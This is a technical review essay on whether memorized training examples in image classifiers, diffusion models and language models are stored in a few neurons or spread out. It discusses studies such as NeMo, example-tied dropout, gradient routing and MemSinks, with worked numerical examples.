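The conclusion assumes that a small count means few neurons store the label, but the count could be small for another reason. Most of what a network has learned about trucks supports the answer "truck", even for a truck labeled "frog". The network may therefore favor the wrong label only slightly, which would make its answer easy to change wherever the label is stored.

For example, suppose the network gives the label with the highest score, and 40 neurons each add 0.25 to the score of an image's training label. Other neurons produce the runner-up's score.

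| | Truck labeled "frog" | Truck labeled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the training label | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 40 × 0.25 = 10 |
| Score of the runner-up | 9 | 6 |
| Lead | 1 | 4 |
| Neurons removed before the answer changes | 5 | 17 |

The counts are close to those Maini and colleagues found, yet both labels are spread evenly over 40 neurons. After five neurons are removed, the network classifies the mislabeled image as "truck", but the other 35 still contribute 8.75 of the original 10 points to "frog". The count is roughly the lead divided by the average contribution of a removed neuron. It can be small because each removed neuron contributes a lot, which would be localization, or because the lead is small, which would be fragility.

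Several findings suggest that a memorized label's lead is small. Baldock and colleagues found that images with a greater prediction depth tend to have a smaller output margin (the difference between the two highest scores), with a correlation of −0.70 on CIFAR-10. Smaller changes to these images' pixels were also enough to flip the answer. These measurements come from test images, so they don't directly give the margins of memorized training images. But mislabeled training images also have great prediction depths, and the early layers still group them with their true class.

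Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks on data with different shares of shuffled labels and ablated units in random order. The networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy on their training data faster than those trained on true labels, and adding random noise to all units had a similar effect. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network that memorizes needs more of its capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove a unit it uses. On this account, memorized labels are vulnerable because they occupy many units, which is nearly the opposite of the first view. However, the experiment compared whole networks, whereas Maini and colleagues compared mislabeled and clean images inside the same network.

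The detection result doesn't settle whether a few neurons hold each memorized example either, because measures unrelated to location also detect wrong labels. One baseline in the comparison by Maini and colleagues records how quickly a network forgets an item when further training leaves it out. It had an AUC of 0.93, better than the neuron count. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures how sharply the loss curves around an image and also identifies mislabeled images well. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method even more like the neuron count, which separates clean from mislabeled items by the number of steps in an adversarial attack on the input. The attack changes the input and the greedy search changes the network, but both would need few steps for an image whose label scores only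 slightly higher than the next class.

The smaller damage to other images is also hard to interpret. The search removed about a third as many neurons for a mislabeled image as for a clean one, so we would expect less damage even if those neurons were no more specific to that image. Comparing the damage after removing equal numbers of neurons would be fairer.

Maini and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether removing the five selected neurons does more than removing any other five. Controlling for margin as well would require comparing mislabeled and clean images that have the same margin. If the mislabeled images still flipped after fewer removals, their labels would have to depend on larger contributions from fewer neurons. The greedy search shows that removing a few well-chosen neurons is enough to flip most memorized labels, but it does not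 show that those neurons hold the labels.

### NeMo and copied images

Hintersdorf and colleagues included the missing control in their study of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from text prompts. The model starts with random noise. At each step, it predicts the noise in the current image and removes part of it. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, and different seeds normally produce different images. But for some training prompts, every seed produces nearly the same image, a copy of the one paired with the prompt in training.

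Hintersdorf and colleagues sorted 500 prompts known to cause copying into two types. With verbatim memorization, the model reproduces the training image itself. With template memorization, it reproduces the composition or certain objects but varies the details. They named their search method NeMo.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one weight matrix turns the prompt's word vectors into keys, which help determine how much each part of the image uses each word. Another turns them into values, which contain the information the image takes from each word. In this study, a neuron is one output of a value matrix, which is a different kind of unit from a feed-forward neuron in a language model. The search covers the value matrices in the first seven of the model's 16 cross-attention layers, because switching off those in later layers hardly affected copying.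 Switching off keys did affect copying, but the resulting images often no longer matched the prompt.

#### A score for copying

Generating finished images after every ablation would be slow, so NeMo uses only the first denoising step. Let x be the starting noise and ε(x, prompt) the model's first prediction of the noise in it. For each of ten seeds, NeMo computes

δ = ε(x, prompt) − x

and rescales the result. For a memorized prompt, δ already shows the outline of the copied image, so it looks similar for every seed. For other prompts, it has no clear structure and varies with the seed. NeMo measures the similarity between two of these patterns with the structural similarity index, which combines the means, variances and covariance of their pixels and equals 1 for identical patterns.

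A prompt counts as memorized if its highest similarity between seeds is above 0.428. Hintersdorf and colleagues set this threshold one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 prompts that are not memorized. This similarity score detects memorized prompts with an AUC of 0.98.

#### Selecting and refining the neurons

NeMo looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorized prompt. For each neuron i, it computes a z-score:

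zᵢ = (aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens of the prompt, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity over ordinary prompts. If a neuron's activation is normally 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the memorized prompt raises it to 5, its z-score is 6. The search then has four steps:

1. Switch off every neuron with a z-score above 5 or below −5, and compute the similarity score again.
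2. While the score is above the threshold, lower the limit of 5 by 0.25 per round and add the k most active neurons of each layer, with k growing by one per round. This also catches neurons whose activation varies so much that their z-scores stay low.
3. Once the score is below the threshold, switch the selected neurons back on, one layer at a time. If the score stays below the threshold without a layer's neurons, drop them from the selection.
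4. Do the same for each remaining neuron separately.

The last two steps reduce the median selection from 26.5 neurons to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

NeMo starts by switching off a set of neurons large enough to stop the copying, then works backward by switching neurons back on. This lets it find pairs that Zero-Out misses, where either neuron alone is enough to trigger a copy. Switching either one back on restores the copy, so NeMo keeps both in its selection.

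But the selection may not be the only one that works. Suppose a copy needs 4 points to appear, and three neurons contribute 2 points each. NeMo switches off all three, then switches the first back on. That gives only 2 points, so the copy does not return and NeMo drops the neuron from the selection. Switching on either of the other two as well would give 4 points, so both stay in the selection. If NeMo had tested a different neuron first, it would have returned a different pair. So when NeMo returns four neurons, switching off those four is enough and none of them can be left out, but a different four might also work.

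#### What happened when the neurons were off

For verbatim prompts, switching off the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between generated and training images from 0.83 to 0.09, as measured by a copy-detection model. Switching off equally many random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Hintersdorf and colleagues used different seeds for the search and the evaluation, so the selected neurons were not just fitted to the ten starting patterns used in the search. The images still matched their prompts about as well as before.

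Copying does not break down when four randomly chosen neurons are turned off, which rules out the simplest form of the fragility objection. The effect also depends on how far the selected neurons are turned down. The similarity was 0.79 at three-quarters of their normal activation, 0.62 at half, and 0.20 at a quarter.

The number of neurons varied widely between prompts. In 28 verbatim prompts, the copy depended on a single neuron, and for two-thirds of verbatim prompts, five or fewer were enough. Template memorization often involved more neurons. About 30% of template prompts needed five or fewer, but about a third needed 50 or more. For a few prompts, NeMo selected more than 100 neurons and the copying still continued. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe memorization in these cases as distributed over many neurons in various layers.

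They also ran NeMo on 500 prompts that were not memorized. It correctly returned no neurons for 442, but returned a median of 62 neurons for the other 58. A long list of neurons is therefore not enough to show that a prompt was memorized.

To measure the effect on other images, they switched off up to 750 of the neurons that NeMo had found for the various prompts and generated images for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Two standard measures of image quality changed only slightly, and no more than when they switched off the same number of random neurons. This supports the claim that the neurons do little besides hold memorized examples. But both measures compare large sets of images as a whole, so they might hardly have changed even if the model had become worse at one narrow subject.

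### Neurons shared by several images

Some neurons were involved in memorizing several images, which counts against the idea that each image has its own neurons. Two neurons in the first value layer, 25 and 221, together accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Neuron 25 was involved in copying several images of people, and neuron 221 in copying several podcast covers. Two neurons in the third value layer were involved in template memorization for several prompts about iPhone cases.

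Switching off neuron 221 to stop the model from copying one podcast cover would also stop it from copying others. That is welcome if all the copies are unwanted, but it means the neuron is not specific to a single example. The subjects also suggest that these neurons respond to a kind of prompt. If so, they may have some function for prompts of that kind even when the model isn't copying, and a quality test on everyday photographs would be unlikely to detect it.

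The neurons also probably don't contain the copied images. Each one outputs a single number per token of the prompt, so four of them could select one image out of many but could hardly describe it in detail. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model, such as convolutional layers, carry it out. They could not stop the copying in those parts. When they switched off a random half of the neurons in a convolutional layer, the model still reproduced the training images, but with lower quality, and sometimes generation failed. Switching off four neurons is thus enough to block the usual path from the prompt to the image, but the details of the image are probably spread over many weights. Later studies have tested whether the model can still reach the image by another path.

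*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, published in November 2026, examines larger units in the same model. Each cross-attention layer consists of several heads, which calculate separately how much each part of the image draws on each word. The paper scores a head by how much the prompt changes this pattern:

score = 1 − cos(pattern with the prompt, pattern without it)

For memorized images, a few heads in the first four layers had much higher scores than the rest, while scores for other images were more even. Turning down the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, but turning down the three lowest-scoring ones had almost no effect. Turning down three random heads had a moderate effect, which the paper attributes to the random choice sometimes including high-scoring heads.

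These results support NeMo's finding that a small part of the early cross-attention layers controls the copying. But the heads also help the model follow ordinary prompts, and the paper warns that switching them off completely may disrupt this and lower image quality. Its method therefore leaves the heads on. It computes the difference between each selected head's activations with and without the prompt, and subtracts only the component along that difference.

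## Second view: memorized text reuses neurons that do other work

The attention heads that trigger the copying of an image also help the generator follow ordinary prompts. According to the second view, most of the neurons that recall a memorized paragraph likewise do other work, as neuron 2 does in the example with texts A and B.

The argument for this view has four steps:

1. A language model's general ability already predicts much of any plausible sentence, so memorization only has to supply the rest.
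2. Training favors small changes to the weights, and adjusting existing features takes smaller changes than building new ones. (A feature is a property of the text that the activations represent, such as the mention of a lost toy.)
3. Training therefore writes the memory into existing features.
4. Removing the memory means changing those features again, which harms other text that depends on them.

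Suppose a model trained on many children's stories memorizes the sentence "Lily lost her red kite and began to cry". The model can predict "began to cry" from other stories, so training only has to make words such as "red" and "kite" more likely. Strengthening a feature for lost toys may be the smallest change that does so. But the fourth step also depends on how much memorization shifts the shared features. If the shift is slight, reversing it may do hardly any harm.

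### What general ability contributes to recall

To measure this contribution, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models. They took a partly trained Pythia model and continued its training twice on the same data, adding new passages at regular intervals in only one of the runs. The other run produced a control model, which approximates a network that never saw the passages, as in the leave-one-out definition. The passages were 100 internet texts more recent than Pythia's training data, and 100 versions of them with the tokens shuffled.

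Five of the six checkpoints (model copies saved at different points in training) reproduced longer stretches of the original texts than of the shuffled versions. If a model stored each passage under some distinctive label, the shuffled versions should have been easy to memorize, because nothing else in the data resembles them. Later checkpoints, which predict ordinary text better, memorized longer stretches than earlier ones, even of the shuffled texts.

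In an experiment with 160-million-weight models, the control model had never seen the memorized passages but correctly predicted about 25% of their tokens. That is well under half, but it probably understates how much general ability helps, because the figure includes shuffled passages and doesn't count cases where the control model ranked the correct token second or third.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the activations at single positions in the opening with activations from unrelated text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. It often did, especially later in the continuation. Many of these later tokens depended on sentence structure instead, as when a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. No single position held the information for a whole passage. Like Zero-Out, though, this test misses cases in which either of two positions is enough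 to produce the token.

They then copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model. Copying at one layer could make the control model produce the next memorized token or two, but almost never four in a row. To find out how much the layer's own weights matter, they compared copying the layer's input, which leaves the control model's weights to compute the output, with copying the output itself:

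R = (success with input copied − success with neither) / (success with output copied − success with neither)

If the control model produces the memorized token in 40% of cases with the input copied, 60% with the output copied and 10% with neither, R is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.6. In most layers, R was above 0.5, so weights not trained on the passages could account for more than half of the layer's contribution to recalling them. R was only about 0.3 in a few lower layers, which probably hold memorized information.

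Huang and colleagues conclude that removing memorized text without degrading the model will be very difficult. But their control model, which has not memorized the passages, has about the same general ability as the copy that did, so some change to the weights would remove the passages and little else. The difficulty is finding that change without a control model for comparison. Ablating whole neurons may also be too crude to make that change.

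### Why training would reuse existing features

The second step of the argument has some theoretical support. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, analyze a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, trained with squared error. Many texts appear once in its training data, and one text appears repeatedly.

The features of each text have a general part and an identifying part. The identifying part of the repeated text, a vector m of length 1, is at right angles to those of all the other texts, so a separate place for the memory exists. Let the size ‖W‖² of a matrix be the sum of its squared entries, let W* be the smallest matrix that gives the right outputs for the other texts, and let Δ be the correction that the repeated text needs. The product W = W₂W₁ can include this correction in two ways:

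- The separated solution uses only the identifying part: W = W* + Δmᵀ. It leaves the outputs for all other texts unchanged and has size ‖W*‖² + ‖Δ‖².
- An entangled solution spreads the correction over the r features that W* already uses and one new one. Its size is at most ‖W*‖² + 2‖Δ‖²/r.

The second bound assumes, among other things, that r > 2, that ‖Δ‖ > 1 and that the entries of W* are small. If ‖Δ‖ = 2 and r = 10, the separated solution adds 4 to the size and the entangled one adds at most 0.8. An earlier theorem states that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from a suitable starting point ends at the smallest W that fits all the data. The separated solution is not the smallest, so training does not end there.

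A smaller example shows why sharing saves weight. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of three features: one that two stories share, and one unique to each story. The network has to output 1 for the memorized story and 0 for the other.

| Solution | Shared feature | Memorized story's own feature | Other story's own feature | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
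| Smallest | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Both solutions fit, and training that starts with all weights at zero reaches the second. Deleting the memorized story's own weight then lowers its output from 1 only to 1/3. Deleting the shared weight as well would lower it to 0, but would also lower the other story's output from 0 to −1/3. If the memorized item were a random string that shared no feature with the other story, training would reach the separated solution, and deleting the string's weight would not change the other story's output.

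The proof compares the sizes of the two kinds of solution, but it assumes without showing that a suitable entangled solution fits the data. In the example, this assumption would fail if the other story had no feature of its own, because that story's target of 0 would force the shared weight to 0 and only the separated solution would fit.

Ghosal and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that entanglement is inherent to current training methods. But the theorem is about a linear network, and large language models are nonlinear, train with a different loss and optimizer, and usually stop before they fit their data exactly. Even for the linear network, the theorem only rules out perfect separation. It would hold if only 1% of a memory were in shared features, and it sets no minimum for the damage that deletion would cause. The theorem also concerns directions in feature space, and one direction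 can involve many neurons, so a memory could be perfectly separate in the theorem's sense and still be impossible to remove by ablating a few neurons.

### Canaries and natural stories

To test the idea in language models, Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 344 million weights on two datasets built from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In the first, 100 ordinary stories each appeared 128 times. In the second, they attached a canary to each of 100 stories and repeated the result 128 times. A canary is an artificial sequence that researchers insert in training data to test memorization. Here, each canary was a string of random tokens. Both datasets also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once.

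They then chose neurons with two of the search methods from Chang and colleagues, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, and ablated the same share of neurons in every layer. A successful deletion should raise the loss on the repeated sequences but not on new stories.

Hard Concrete caused some forgetting on both datasets, but it also damaged the model's predictions for new stories. Integrated gradients generally did less damage. It was highly effective at removing the canaries but much less effective at removing the natural stories. With both methods, deletion harmed the model more when the memorized text was natural, as the second view predicts.

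Part of the difference in forgetting may come from how it is measured. A model that had never seen a story would still predict it about as well as any other new story, so complete forgetting raises the loss only to that level, say 2 per token. The loss on a canary made of random tokens can rise much further, to ln 50,000 = 10.8 per token if the model guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. The same increase in loss therefore means more complete forgetting for a story than for a canary. This objection does not affect the other measure, the loss on new stories.

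The search methods may also be partly responsible. Neither accounts for the effect on other text, so both will tend to return general neurons for a natural story, even if a more specific set exists. The experiment is good evidence that these two methods cannot cleanly remove natural text, but weaker evidence that no method could. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that models need a training method that reserves neurons for memorized text from the start.

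They also tracked a model as it trained on the repeated natural stories. Its loss on these stories and on new ones fell together, so memorization did not have a separate phase. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found something similar in Pythia models. After 10,000 training steps, the 1-billion-weight model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorize. Around the same time, its score on a test of basic grammar reached a first plateau. This timing does not prove that memorization and general language skills use the same neurons, but it means that training could build them together.

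### Stopping recall with a few heads or weights

Other studies have stopped models from recalling text by changing a very small part of the model, which seems to contradict the second view. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model that reproduced the last 50 tokens of 442 paragraphs exactly when given the first 50. The memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did.

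To look for specific weights, Stoehr and colleagues used an objective that raises the loss on a memorized paragraph and penalizes any change in the model's predictions for paragraphs it has not memorized. The penalty serves the same purpose as the second term in Maini and colleagues' search. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mainly to rare words, and the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it receives from the head is −0.97. In one newsletter notice, the head attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Replacing "email" with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. They suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

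Such a head responds to rare words in any text rather than storing one paragraph, so it fits the second view at least as well as the first. But Stoehr and colleagues also retrained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under their objective. This removed the memorized paragraphs more effectively than retraining all the weights, and changed the other paragraphs less. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. The relevant weights are therefore fairly concentrated, though they still found it difficult to leave other text unchanged.

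Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, offer a way to reconcile concentrated and distributed recall. In the same model, they searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that reproduce one of the network's behaviors. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, controlled whether the model began to recite a memorized passage and could also interrupt a recitation already under way. A circuit of 14 connections could interrupt a recitation but had little control over whether one began.

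Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts the recall, while the memorized content is stored throughout the model. They did not test this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why one head can matter so much to passages whose content has no single location. Their result also depends heavily on how they built the comparison, since the circuits performed poorly when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from closely matched texts.

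The strongest evidence against entanglement with general ability comes from Eichin and colleagues. They ranked the weights of Pythia models by how much each had helped lower the loss on memorized sequences during training. In the 1-billion-weight model, setting about one weight in 50,000 to zero stopped the model from exactly recalling any of the memorized sequences in their sample, while the loss on a control sample rose by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion weights, intervening on a single attention head was enough. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, also cut recall sharply by removing many heads, without worsening predictions on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads.

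The ablation by Eichin and colleagues suppressed all the sampled sequences at once, so it separates memorization from general ability but doesn't separate memorized sequences from each other. A user who wants to delete one telephone number and keep a memorized poem would need a method that does. The test for side effects was also narrow, because it measured loss on a small control sample and could miss damage to particular abilities.

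### Different kinds of memorized example

Supporters of the first view can reply that its best evidence comes from examples that have little in common with the rest of the data. A model cannot use general ability to label a picture of a truck "frog" or to predict the next token of a random canary, so it has to rely entirely on memorization. Such items may be separable even if natural stories are not. The canary experiment supports this reply, as does the small example above, in which an item with no shared feature gets its own weight.

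But wrong labels can also depend on general computations. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. Around step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these problems, although the training data contained only wrong answers to them. It began to give the memorized answers after step 5,000, so memorization was a separate phase, unlike with natural stories. Even after memorization, the activations partway through the network still pointed to the correct first digit about half the time.

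Du and colleagues then compared neurons before and after memorization. One neuron was normally very active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. Memorization lowered the neuron's activation on this problem from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its general pattern much the same. The wrong answer therefore depends on a small exception in a neuron that also responds to other sums, as the second view predicts.

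Du and colleagues could still remove this memory. When they replaced the activations in a later layer with those from the model before memorization, the model gave the memorized wrong answers much less often and still solved new problems. Ablating the neuron would be worse because it would also remove the neuron's contribution to other sums. A memory that shares neurons with general ability can therefore be removed separately with a more precise change, at least by someone who has kept an earlier copy of the model.

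Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize different kinds of memorized text from a model's attention patterns. They call a memorized text "guessed" if it follows a repeating template or if its continuation overlaps heavily with its opening, and "recalled" otherwise. The classifiers scored at least 89% for each of the three groups (guessed, recalled and non-memorized text). An earlier scheme, based partly on the number of copies in the training data, reached only 64.7% for its worst group.

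Guessed text had distinctive attention patterns in the lower layers, while recalled text had them in the upper layers, between neighboring tokens. Dentan and colleagues infer that the head found by Stoehr and colleagues mainly concerns guessed text and may not matter for other kinds. But guessed text can't fully explain the importance of the lower layers, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and sequences with repeated parts, which removes much of the guessed text, and still found that memorization mostly involved the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues looked at attention patterns in the finished model, whereas Eichin and colleagues looked at which weights learned the sequences.

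The number of times a sequence appears in the training data may matter too. Eichin and colleagues compared memorized sequences that occurred more than five times with rarer ones. Training on other text tended to undo the model's memory of the frequent sequences, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. The same training had almost no effect on its memory of the rare ones. This suggests that rare memorized sequences depend on directions in the weights that other text hardly uses, which is close to the first view.

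However, models may not memorize rare sequences at all. Huang and colleagues inspected the rare sequences that a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model seemed to have memorized. About half were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and the rest were variants of other texts, number series, repetitions or combinations of common patterns. The model could complete some of them before training on them. If the rare sequences in the other study are similar, their apparent independence from other text may only mean that the model had little to memorize.

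The kind of example probably explains part of the disagreement between the two views, but the studies also differ in other ways. Maini and colleagues flipped one label in an image classifier, while a language model has to get dozens of tokens right in a row. Ghosal and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the kind of example, because they use the same model design and search methods for canaries and stories. They do not include wrong labels, and nobody has yet tried the search by Maini and colleagues, which penalizes harm to other examples, on the same canaries and stories.

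## Third view: training can confine memorized examples to chosen neurons

Unlike the first two views, which concern networks trained in the ordinary way, the third concerns what a different kind of training could achieve. If researchers reserve certain neurons for memorized examples before training starts, they don't have to search for the examples afterwards and can delete them by switching off those neurons. The third view is compatible with the second, which led Ghosal and colleagues to design one such method.

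For this to work, the rest of the network must not also store the examples, and it must still function when the reserved neurons are turned off.

### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, which keeps a network from relying too much on any of them. Maini and colleagues adapted it after their greedy search on image classifiers. In their version, example-tied dropout, the choice of neurons depends on the training image:

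1. A fixed share of the neurons in each layer, p_gen, is on for every image. These are the shared neurons.
2. Each image also gets a small set of the remaining neurons, which is on only when the network trains on that image. A second fraction, p_mem, sets the size of this set.
3. At test time, only the shared neurons are on.

The shared neurons process the truck labeled "frog" along with thousands of trucks labeled "truck", so changing them to make the network output "frog" for this image will tend to cause errors on the others. The image's own neurons can raise the network's score for "frog" with much less effect on the other trucks.

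Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks this way with 10% wrong labels, and measured accuracy before and after switching off the reserved neurons:

| Dataset | Reserved neurons | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy on clean training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.3% | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | off | 3.1% | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
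| MNIST | off | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | on | 99.6% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | off | 1.4% | 95.8% | 89.6% |

A network that was never trained on a mislabeled image would still sometimes predict the image's assigned wrong label by chance. If it misclassified these images as often as the test images, and its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict the assigned label for 17.3%/9 = 1.9% of the mislabeled images in CIFAR-10, 1.2% in SVHN and 0.1% in MNIST. The measured rates are only slightly higher, so the shared neurons retained very little memory of the wrong labels.

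The removal also lowered accuracy on the clean training images of CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points. Most of the images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual, or mislabeled in the original dataset. The network had probably memorized them, like the blurred otter, so deleting memorized examples should cause these errors. But some memorization remained. A network with no memory of individual images should be about as accurate on clean training images as on test images, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy was still eight points higher on the training images. The shared neurons therefore seem to retain more memory of correctly labeled images than of wrong labels.

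The size of the shared group also matters. Maini and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two fractions on CIFAR-10. With p_mem at 0.2, raising p_gen from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy on clean training images after the removal from 86.9% to 95.0%, but it also increased the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 2.8% to 6.9%. With p_mem at 0.1, the same change raised accuracy from 84.2% to 93.0% and the share of wrong labels reproduced from 2.9% to 4.9%. A larger shared group can learn more general features, but it can also memorize more exceptions.

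The memorized labels are confined because the same image always activates the same neurons. Two controls show that using fewer neurons during training is not enough to confine them. A network trained with ordinary dropout reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels, and a sparse network with 40% of its weights reproduced 99.8%.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested example-tied dropout on other kinds of bad data. The method worked well for random wrong labels but failed when an attacker had added the same small mark to many images and given them all the same label. The network can learn this mark like any other pattern, so the shared neurons store it. By the leave-one-out definition, such images are hardly memorized, because a network trained without one of them would still learn the mark from the others.

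They also found that test accuracy was lower with example-tied dropout, which the table does not show. Averaged over their CIFAR-10 experiments, it was 88.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network the same size as the shared part. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the loss to optimizing a network that includes reserved neurons but then using a smaller one without them. Maini and colleagues saw test accuracy rise, but they compared the same network with its reserved neurons on and off.

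The sets of neurons reserved for different images overlap, and Maini and colleagues switched off all the reserved neurons together. Their results show that memorized images can be separated from general ability, but not that one image can be deleted while the rest are kept.

### Gradient masking

Every image still updates the shared neurons in example-tied dropout, so nothing strictly prevents them from memorizing it. A more direct approach is to block those updates. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss from the last layer back to the first. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change only the backward pass. If the output of a unit v feeds into several units u, they compute the gradient at v as

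G(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where G(u) is the gradient already computed at u. The researcher chooses the factors α for each training item. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. In this way, an item can be made to update only certain neurons, although all neurons still contribute to the output.

Cloud and colleagues used this to confine whole topics. They trained a language model with 0.7 billion weights and sent the gradients for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss per token by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After they also retrained the model on two biology texts, its loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only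 0.03 higher on web text.

They also report an effect called absorption, in which the chosen neurons take over related content not assigned to them. For example, assigning the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations caused that dimension to also represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Absorption helps to remove a topic when some of the relevant texts are unlabeled. It would be a disadvantage when deleting a single document, since the chosen neurons might absorb knowledge that the model should keep.

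Ghosal and colleagues applied gradient masking to single texts, using the repeated children's stories from their comparison with canaries. In the feed-forward layers, the repeated stories updated only the reserved neurons, and the stories that appeared once updated only the other neurons. This separation caused two problems.

The model learned worse than with ordinary training, even with all neurons on. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 stories in the training run, or 39%, and the general neurons learned nothing from them. Repeated text can also teach a model general skills. In the same setting, an ordinary model predicted new stories better when its training included the repetitions.

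Switching off the reserved neurons also made predictions for new stories worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neurons that train separately still come to depend on each other. Suppose the right score for a word in a new story is 5, and the reserved neurons, which are on for every story, happen to add 2. The general neurons then learn to add only 3, so the score falls to 3 when the reserved neurons are off. If the reserved neurons had never memorized anything, the general neurons would have learned to add the full 5.

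Ghosal and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple linear network that sees the memorized example once and then takes N more training steps on other data. They compare it, after removing its reserved neurons, with a network that never saw the example. For an input x, the outputs of the two networks differ by at least

N · γ · (1 − γ)ᴺ · c² · ‖x‖

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and c is a positive lower bound on how similar any two examples are. The guarantee disappears if some examples have nothing in common, because the reserved neurons may then add nothing to the outputs for other data. The formula grows only until N is about 1/γ and then shrinks toward zero. The theorem therefore proves that the two networks differ, but not that the difference keeps growing in proportion to N, which is how Ghosal and colleagues summarize it.

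Co-adaptation may not be the only cause of the damage in the language model. In the feed-forward layers, only the reserved neurons learned from the repeated stories, so they probably acquired some general language skills as well. Switching them off would remove those skills even if the other neurons had not adapted to the reserved ones.

Later methods for removing whole subjects avoid co-adaptation by changing the forward pass too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switch off the reserved part whenever the model trains on text they have identified as harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, and it slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%.

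Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, address both problems. In their 800-million-weight model, general text activates a randomly chosen reserved module in 20% of the training batches, so the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. Text on a reserved subject, such as virology, always updates that subject's module and updates the rest of the model half the time. But each subject needs a separate module of about 49 million weights, which is practical for four subjects but not for millions of documents.

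### MemSinks

For single texts, Ghosal and colleagues returned to the idea behind example-tied dropout. Their method, MemSinks (short for "memorization sinks"), gives every sequence an identifier, which a fixed pseudo-random rule maps to some of the reserved neurons. All copies of a sequence have the same identifier and so activate the same neurons, called sinks. The shared neurons are active for every sequence and learn from all of them, including repeated ones.

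In the main experiment, each feed-forward layer had 4,096 neurons. About 2,870 of them (70%) were shared, and the other 1,230 or so were sinks. Each sequence activated about 370 sinks (30%). There were far fewer sinks than sequences, so each sink was active for many of them.

#### The cycle of learning and forgetting

The shared neurons can learn from every sequence, so to keep them from memorizing, MemSinks relies on a cycle that also occurs in ordinary training. When a repeated story comes up, the model gets better at predicting it. Training on other stories then partly undoes this, and the model relearns the story at the next repetition. General skills don't fade in the same way, because many different stories reinforce them.

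Suppose a story comes up once every 40 steps. Each time, the score of its memorized continuation rises by 1 in every group of neurons that is on. Each step on another story lowers the score by 0.02 in the neurons that are on for that story:

- In the shared neurons, the score rises by 1 − 39 × 0.02 = 0.22 per cycle.
- The story's sinks are on for only 30% of the other stories, so their score rises by 1 − 0.3 × 39 × 0.02 = 0.77 per cycle.

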